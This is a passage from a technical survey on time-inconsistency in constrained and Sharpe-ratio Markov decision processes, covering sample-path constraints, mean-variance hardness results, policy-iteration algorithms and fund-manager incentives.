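An adjusted limit can also be far too loose. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person wants to be broke at most 30 percent of the time and has a 1 percent chance of winning a lottery. Without a win, the person can follow a plan that leaves them broke 20 percent of the time. Even if a winner were broke forever, the expected share of time spent broke would be only 20.8 percent. Because winning is so unlikely, the constraint allows the winner to squander everything.

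### Constraints on every run

Haviv proposes requiring that the long-run average stay within the limit with probability one. A policy then meets the constraint from the start only if it also meets it from every state the process can reach. The lottery winner could no longer squander the money, because the runs in which the person loses wouldn't offset the spending.

This kind of constraint also rules out choosing between quick and careful work at random once at the start, since a quarter of the runs would have a success rate of 50 percent. The agent can still choose at random for each task separately or follow the cycle of three careful tasks and one quick one.

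*Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (Ross and Varadarajan, 1989) finds that constraining every run is equivalent to constraining the expected average for some classes of MDPs but leads to different policies in many others. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) proves that, for processes with several recurrent classes, some stationary policy comes as close as desired to the best result if at least one policy meets the constraint in every run.

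However, the remedy doesn't solve Haviv's example. Half of all runs enter region 1, where the share of bad states is 20 percent whatever the agent does, so no policy meets the limit in every run. Chong and colleagues propose applying the limit only where the agent's decision makes a difference, which here means regions 2 and 3. The agent then takes action $b$ whether it plans from $x$ or from $y$.

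This makes the plan consistent by giving up the original limit, since the expected share of bad states rises to 15 percent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. If a regulator wants to cap the total harm from a large fleet of machines, the machines in region 1 count toward that total, and the others have to compensate for them. If the limit protects the user of each machine, a user in region 3 isn't harmed by what happens in region 1, so action $b$ is acceptable.

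A stricter requirement makes the constraint hold again after every possible history. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies this for agents that can't fully observe the state, and proves that some optimal policy is deterministic, although its actions may depend on the history. A lottery helps under an ordinary constraint because a safe action can offset a risky one. Under the stricter requirement, the safe action no longer counts once the agent has drawn the risky one, so the risky action has to meet the constraint on its own. If the agent in the example needed an 80 percent chance of success on every task, it would always have to work carefully, and its output would fall from 1.25 units per task to 1.

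## Ratios of mean reward to variability

The Sharpe ratio divides an agent's mean reward by the standard deviation of that reward. One more unit of reward in a run can raise or lower the standard deviation, depending on what the agent earns in other runs. An agent that maximizes the Sharpe ratio may therefore plan to turn down free reward after a lucky start, then reject that plan once the lucky start has occurred.

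### Two kinds of variability

The denominator can measure how much the total reward varies between runs, or how much single rewards vary around their long-run mean. Ma and colleagues use the second measure and call the variance of single rewards the steady-state variance. The two measures can differ greatly. In each of the following processes, half of the single rewards are 0 and half are 2, so their mean and standard deviation are both 1.

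| How the rewards arise | Ratio for single rewards | Ratio for the total of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 alternate | 1 | No finite value |
| A new coin toss at every step | 1 | 10 |
| One coin toss for each block of 100 steps | 1 | 1 |

If the rewards alternate, the total is always 100, so its standard deviation is zero. With a new toss at every step, good and bad results partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 10. With one toss per block, the total is either 0 or 200, and its standard deviation is 100. The ratio for single rewards ignores the order in which they arrive, while the ratio for the total depends heavily on it. (Computing a Sharpe ratio within each run and then averaging over runs is a third possibility, with the same need for a record as other expected ratios.)

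### Turning down a reward after a lucky start

Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then chooses whether to take a sure reward of 1. Finally, it gains or loses 0.2 with equal probability. The agent maximizes the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation of its total reward across runs.

| Plan | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure reward | 1.5 | 0.54 | 2.79 |
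| Take it only after a first reward of 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| Take it only after a first reward of 1 | 1.0 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Never take it | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.93 |

The best plan is to decline the sure reward after a lucky start. The total is then 1 in every run, apart from the final 0.2. This lowers the mean reward by a third compared with always taking the sure reward, but removes most of the variability.

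After a first reward of 1, the agent abandons its plan to decline the sure reward under either method of evaluation. Under whole-record evaluation, taking the sure reward gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, for a ratio of 10, while declining gives a ratio of 5. Under forward-only evaluation, the ratios are 5 for taking it and 0 for declining. After an unlucky start, the agent takes the sure reward as planned. An agent that replans midway therefore always takes it and gets a ratio of 2.79 across runs.

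As with the ratio of expectations, remembering the past doesn't help, because the plan depends on a branch that didn't happen. The agent plans to stop at 1 after a lucky start because it can't get more than 1 after an unlucky one.

A target for the total reward plays the role that the exchange rate $\lambda$ played for success rates. Let $W$ be the total reward, $m$ its mean and $S$ its Sharpe ratio. For any number $c$,

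$$E\big[(1-cW)^2\big]=1-2cm+c^2E[W^2],$$

which is smallest at $c=m/E[W^2]$, where it equals $1/(1+S^2)$. If some plan has a positive mean, the agent can therefore maximize $S$ by choosing the plan and a positive $c$ together to make this expression as small as possible. For a fixed $c$, this means keeping the total close to the target $1/c$, with a penalty for the squared distance. The penalty depends only on the final total of each run, so the Bellman equation works again if the state includes the reward so far. A deterministic policy is enough, although it may need this record.

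In the example, the target is 1.04. After a lucky start, declining the sure reward leaves the total near the target, while taking it overshoots the target by almost 1. If the agent recalculates the target after the lucky start, the target rises to 2.02 and the sure reward becomes worth taking.

This reversal can also happen without division. An agent that maximizes the mean minus $\beta$ times the variance, for a fixed $\beta$, scores $1.5-0.29\beta$ if it always takes the sure reward and $1-0.04\beta$ if it declines it after a lucky start. It therefore plans to decline if $\beta$ is greater than 2. But after a lucky start, both options have a variance of 0.04, so it takes the sure reward whatever $\beta$ is.

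### When more reward lowers the score

For the same first reward and the same final 0.2, an agent that always takes the sure reward ends each run with a total at least as high as that of the agent that declines it. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, note that an agent concerned with mean and variance may even seek losses after unexpectedly large early rewards to keep the variance small.

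Throwing away gains can raise the Sharpe ratio even without a sequence of decisions. In *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance*, Zhitlukhin (2018) gives the example of a normally distributed return with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If the investor throws away the part of any return above 1, the mean falls to about 0.60 and the standard deviation to 0.58, so the Sharpe ratio rises from 1 to 1.03.

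Zhitlukhin proposes the monotone Sharpe ratio, the highest Sharpe ratio that an investor could reach by throwing away part of the return. If one return is never lower than another, its monotone ratio can't be lower either. The ratio is useful only when losses are possible, because it has no finite value if the return is never negative and sometimes positive. In the two-stage example, an agent that always takes the sure reward gets at least 0.8, so it could throw away everything above 0.8 and have no variability.

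### Variance limits, lotteries and memory

An agent can also maximize its mean reward subject to a limit on the variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis study this problem for the total reward over a fixed number of steps and show with small examples that both lotteries and memory can help.

In one example, an agent makes a single choice between a safe action, whose reward has a mean and variance of 0, and a risky action, whose reward has a mean and variance of 1. The variance may not exceed 1/2, so a deterministic agent has to choose the safe action and earns nothing. An agent that chooses the risky action with probability $p$ has a mean reward of $p$ and a variance of $2p-p^2$, so it can earn about 0.29 on average by setting $p$ to that value. Randomizing helps here because of the variance limit. Without a limit, an agent that maximizes a Sharpe ratio of its total reward doesn't need to randomize.

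The memory example resembles the two-stage problem without the final 0.2. The agent can stop at once with nothing, or receive 0 or 1 by chance and then choose between a further 0 and a further 1. The variance of its total reward must be zero. If its second choice can't depend on the first reward, the total always varies, so the agent has to stop at once. If it remembers the first reward, it can always choose the second to make the total 1.

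Remembering more than the reward so far can also help an agent that isn't allowed to randomize. Suppose it passes through one of two states by chance before it chooses between a safe and a risky action. The state doesn't affect the rewards, but the agent can use it as a lottery by taking the risky action only if it passed through the less likely state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that an agent allowed to randomize needs to know only the time, the current state and the reward so far.

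Finding the best policy is hard even with this short record. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that deciding whether any policy can meet given limits on mean and variance is NP-hard. In their proof, a run has a 1/2 probability of ending immediately with a total of zero. Otherwise, the agent goes through a list of whole numbers and adds or subtracts each one. The variance is zero only if the additions and subtractions cancel, which requires dividing the numbers into two groups with the same sum, a well-known hard problem.

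With a small change, the argument also applies to the Sharpe ratio. If every run also pays a fixed reward of 1 and randomly adds or subtracts 0.2, the best Sharpe ratio is 5 when such a division exists and at most 2.79 when it doesn't. A fast method for finding the best Sharpe ratio of a total would therefore also solve the division problem.

The problem is hard partly because the rewards can be large numbers. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give exact and approximate algorithms whose running time grows with the size of the rewards, so the problem is manageable when the rewards are small whole numbers. These algorithms assume that the agent can base its actions on the reward it has received so far. Planning is harder with simpler policies that use only the time and the current state, because the problem then remains hard even when the rewards are small.

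The proof uses logical puzzles with several true-or-false variables. Chance first picks one condition of the puzzle, and the agent picks a variable to satisfy it, which earns 1 or −1. The agent then chooses a second reward of 1 or −1 at that variable, and the two rewards must sum to zero. An agent with a record of the first reward can choose the second to cancel it. Without that record, the agent must make the same choice at a variable whichever condition led it there, so finding choices that always work amounts to solving the puzzle.

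### An algorithm for a fixed number of steps

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, maximize the mean of the total reward minus a fixed weight times its variance. Their method treats the variance much like the target above, although their objective isn't a ratio. The variance of $W$ is the smallest value of $E[(W-y)^2]$ over all numbers $y$, reached when $y$ equals the mean. The agent can therefore replace the unknown mean with a guess, which Xia and Yu call the pseudo mean.

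For a given guess $y$, the objective is the expected value of $W-\beta(W-y)^2$. The agent adds to the state the amount of reward it still needs to reach $y$, and the Bellman equation gives the best policy. The agent then sets $y$ to the mean of $W$ under that policy and solves the problem again. Xia and Yu prove that the objective rises until the method reaches a local optimum, where small changes can't improve the result. They also prove that some deterministic policy that uses the history is the best overall.

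A local optimum can be much worse than the best plan. In the two-stage example with $\beta=4$, the method can start from the policy that always takes the sure reward, which has a mean of 1.5, so $y=1.5$. Totals of 1 and 2 are equally far from this guess, so after a lucky start the agent prefers 2 and takes the sure reward. After an unlucky start, it prefers 1 to 0 and also takes the sure reward. The policy doesn't change, so the method stops at a value of 1.5 − 4 × 0.29 = 0.34. Declining the sure reward after a lucky start would give 1 − 4 × 0.04 = 0.84, but the method finds this plan only from a better starting guess.

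Xia and Yu give a condition under which their method reaches the global optimum, and show that a standard portfolio problem meets it. In their numerical examples, the method always found the global optimum for the portfolio problem and for controlling a queue, but only local optima for managing an inventory. Because of the hardness result, a fast method that always finds the global optimum is unlikely to exist.

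### Steady-state variability needs no record

The Sharpe ratio for single rewards is much easier to plan for. Suppose the two-stage example repeats forever, with the final 0.2 included in the second reward of each cycle. Always taking the sure reward gives a mean of 0.75 per step and a ratio of 1.65. Declining it after a lucky start gives a mean of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.96. Declining is the best policy for the total because placing a 0 next to a 1 keeps each cycle's total steady, but it does poorly here because it makes single rewards vary more.

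Ma and colleagues prove that some stationary deterministic policy maximizes the steady-state Sharpe ratio. The mean reward $\eta$ and the mean squared reward $M$ are linear in the occupancy measure, so the variance $\zeta=M-\eta^2$ is concave, and so is the standard deviation. The standard deviation of a mixture of two policies is therefore at least the average of their standard deviations, because any difference between their means adds to the spread. The highest Sharpe ratio is then at a corner of the set of occupancy measures, by the same geometric test as for other ratios.

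The results for long-run averages assume that the starting state has no lasting effect under any policy, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan. With discounted rewards, a stationary deterministic policy is again enough, but the best one may depend on the starting distribution.

Their algorithm, Sharpe ratio policy iteration, combines Dinkelbach's method with a pseudo mean. Since $\zeta=M-\eta^2$, the squared Sharpe ratio equals $M/\zeta-1$. The agent can thus maximize $M/\zeta$, which Dinkelbach's method turns into

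$$M-\kappa\,\zeta.$$

At the optimum, $\kappa$ equals 1 plus the squared Sharpe ratio. This isn't an ordinary MDP yet, because the variance depends on the policy's own mean. So the algorithm guesses a mean $y$ and gives the agent

$$r^2-\kappa\,(r-y)^2$$

at each step. For a fixed $\kappa$ and $y$, this is an ordinary reward, and standard policy iteration finds the best policy.

The average of the new rewards is $M-\kappa\zeta-\kappa(\eta-y)^2$, so a wrong guess lowers a policy's value, and lowers it more the further the policy's mean is from $y$. If the winning policy's mean is at distance $g$ from $y$, any policy with a mean closer to $y$ scored no higher than the winner despite a smaller reduction, so it is no better by the true objective. The algorithm can therefore rule out all means within $g$ of $y$ and try the midpoint of a remaining interval. When it has covered the whole range of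 possible means, it has found the best policy for the current $\kappa$. It then sets $\kappa$ to that policy's $M/\zeta$ and repeats the search until $\kappa$ stops changing.

This gives the global optimum, not just a local one. However, after subtracting the riskless reward, Ma and colleagues assign a large artificial variance to any policy with zero variance so that it can't be chosen as optimal. Because they work with the squared ratio, they also assume that the best Sharpe ratio is positive and larger in absolute value than any negative one.

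Their main experiment has three states with three actions each. Starting from $\kappa=0$, the algorithm first found a policy with a mean reward of 6.17 and a standard deviation of 2.19, a Sharpe ratio of 2.81. In the next round it found the optimal policy, which has a mean of 4.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, a ratio of 9.90. The optimal policy's mean is about a quarter lower than the first policy's, but its standard deviation is almost four fifths lower. A third round confirmed that no policy has a higher ratio.

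The basic algorithm solved 17 ordinary MDPs to do this. A faster version, which updates $\kappa$ as soon as it finds a better policy, solved 9. Ma and colleagues also counted how many ordinary MDPs the two versions had to solve on randomly generated problems.

| States, and actions per state | Basic version | Faster version | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 13 | 1,540 |
| 10 | 144 | 93 | about $2\times10^{20}$ |
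| 100 | 7,008 | 3,140 | about $2\times10^{400}$ |

The counts are far below the limit, but they rise faster than the "almost linear" growth that Ma and colleagues describe. When the number of states and the number of actions per state both increased tenfold, the faster version needed 34 times as many solutions and the basic version needed 49 times as many. The experiments assume that the agent knows all probabilities and rewards, so they don't test whether it could learn the policy from experience. They also don't compare the method with older ones.

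Matthew Sobel (1985) studied the same ratio with a linear program. According to Ma and colleagues, his program adds one constraint to the usual program for the average reward, and he traces how the solution changes as a parameter changes. An extra constraint is useful because once the mean is fixed, minimizing the variance is the same as minimizing $M$, which is linear. Ma and colleagues say Sobel's method guarantees only a local optimum. They also argue that mathematical programs of this kind become too large for big problems, whereas their own method breaks the problem down into ordinary MDPs. They leave the Sharpe ratio of a total reward to future work.

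### Managers judged by a Sharpe ratio

Investors often judge fund managers by a Sharpe ratio, which gives the managers a reason to change their risk as results come in. Zhitlukhin works out the best plan for an investor who can trade one risky asset continuously until a fixed date. Let $\mu$ be the asset's expected return per year above the riskless rate, $\sigma$ its yearly standard deviation, and $X$ the gain so far. A plan with the highest Sharpe ratio for the final gain always invests the amount

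$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,(c-X)$$

in the risky asset, where $c$ is a target gain. Any positive $c$ gives the same ratio, because it only changes the scale. The investor takes less risk after gains and more after losses, and approaches the target without ever reaching it.

This plan carries a risk of rare but large losses. Suppose $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.4 and the investor trades for ten years. Zhitlukhin's formulas then give a Sharpe ratio of 1.99, against 1.26 for an investor who always keeps the same amount in the risky asset. The chance of losing money is also lower, at 3 percent instead of 10. But in the worst 0.1 percent of runs, the investor who follows the target loses at least 4.4 times the mean gain, against at least 1.4 times for the other investor. The plan still has the higher Sharpe ratio because such losses are too rare to raise the standard deviation much.

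Zhitlukhin acknowledges that his solutions are time-inconsistent. An investor who has a gain and counts past gains in the ratio can secure it by selling the risky asset at once. The remaining variability is then zero and the ratio is unbounded, so the original plan looks far too risky.

The best plan also depends on when the evaluation ends. In the same example, suppose the investor cares about the total gain over ten years, but the manager maximizes the Sharpe ratio of each shorter period separately, with the same target each time.

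| Period over which the manager is judged | Sharpe ratio over ten years |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.32 |
| Five years | 1.57 |
| Ten years | 1.99 |

A manager who is judged every year therefore gives the investor a ratio a third lower than it could be, even though each year's plan is the best possible for that year. The manager disregards past gains and losses at the start of each year, while the ten-year plan adjusts to them throughout.

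Cvitanic, Lazrak and Wang (2008), in *Implications of the Sharpe ratio as a performance measure in multi-period settings*, find that a manager's focus on a short horizon harms an investor with a longer one. If returns are independent from one period to the next, the loss is significant even when the horizons are not very different. The loss is larger if returns are mean-reverting, so that good periods tend to follow bad ones. One likely reason is that a manager with a short horizon gains little from a recovery after the evaluation.

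Cvitanic and colleagues also find that managers tend to increase risk late in the period after bad results and reduce it after good ones. The same incentive exists if investors calculate the ratio from the monthly returns in a single record, as they often do in practice. Suppose a manager normally earns 1 percent a month above the riskless rate, with a standard deviation of 4 percent. Halfway through the record, the mean so far is $m_1$ and the standard deviation is 4 percent. If the second half goes as expected, the manager gets the highest ratio for the whole record by multiplying the usual risk by

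$$k=\frac{1}{m_1}\cdot\frac{16+m_1^2}{17},$$

with $m_1$ in percent and positive.

| Mean return in the first half | Ratio with the usual risk | Best risk, $k$ | Ratio with the best risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.372 | 0.59 | 0.386 |
| 1.0% | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 0.5% | 0.187 | 1.91 | 0.196 |

Lowering risk after a good first half gives the good months more influence on the combined ratio, while raising risk after a poor first half gives more influence to the months still to come. If the first half has a negative mean, every further increase in risk raises the expected record's ratio, so the manager should take as much risk as possible.

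The improvements in the table are only 4 to 5 percent, but they require no skill. The second half's own ratio is 0.25 whatever $k$ is, because its mean and standard deviation change in proportion. An investor who compares managers by their ratios could therefore mistake a change in risk for better investing.

A score that averages a fixed function of each month's return would remove this incentive, because it is a sum divided by a fixed number of months. The function can still penalize risk if it counts losses more heavily than equal gains. But the score would no longer measure reward per unit of risk, and someone would have to decide how heavily to count losses.

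### Making the criterion time-consistent

One response to the inconsistency is to choose an equilibrium plan, which the agent will follow at every stage. In the two-stage example, the equilibrium plan always takes the sure reward and has a ratio of 2.79 instead of 5. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz calculate how much worse an equilibrium plan does in a portfolio problem where an investor trades mean wealth against its variance. The plan that is best at the start invests in proportion to how far wealth is from a target, as in Zhitlukhin's problem, while the equilibrium plan ignores current wealth.

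In their numerical example, the equilibrium falls further behind the best plan as the number of periods grows. The two plans are equally good over one period. Over 10 periods, the best plan improves the objective by 0.48 compared with holding only the riskless asset, and the equilibrium improves it by 0.40. Over 50 periods, their formulas give improvements of 6.11 for the best plan and 2.00 for the equilibrium.

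Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz instead keep the objective and enlarge the state to the probability distribution of wealth over all runs. An action is a rule that assigns an investment to every level of wealth. Each action fully determines the next distribution, so the Bellman equation holds. The resulting plan is the one that was best at the start. In the two-stage example, the state after the first reward is that half of the runs have 0 and half have 1. The best rule is to take the sure reward only in the runs with 0.

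This makes the plan time-consistent only for an agent that keeps evaluating all runs together. An agent that knows it was lucky has to ignore this when it evaluates the plan, so the method doesn't answer the objection that the other branch can no longer happen. The method is also hard to compute because, as Xia and Yu point out, a distribution is a continuous state with many dimensions.

In *Time consistency of the mean-risk problem*, Kováčová and Rudloff (2020) change the objective in two ways. First, they replace the variance with a time-consistent risk measure, meaning that the risk of a position today can be calculated from its risk tomorrow. Their risk measures are also monotone, so a position that never pays less than another can't be riskier. Second, they calculate the efficient frontier instead of combining mean and risk into one number. The frontier is the set of plans for which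 no alternative has a better mean without more risk, or less risk without a worse mean.

The method calculates the frontier at each date from the frontiers at the next, so it works backwards like ordinary dynamic programming but passes back a set of results instead of a single value. Kováčová and Rudloff apply it to a market with two assets over 2,500 periods, about ten years of daily trading. The investor picks a point on the first frontier, and the method calculates the trades that lead there.

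An agent that uses such a risk measure in the two-stage example never declines the sure reward. For instance, if risk depends on the lowest possible total, both plans have a lowest total of 0.8, but always taking the reward has a mean of 1.5 instead of 1. The agent rejects the plan with the highest Sharpe ratio because it does not count unusually high totals as a risk.

The plan stays on the efficient frontier at every later date, but the weight it places on risk relative to the mean can change with time and with the investor's results. Kováčová and Rudloff treat this changing weight as part of the solution. An investor who keeps the original weight might prefer another point on a later frontier. Kováčová and Rudloff's method guarantees that no other plan becomes better in both mean and risk, but it doesn't guarantee that the investor will always rank the original plan first.
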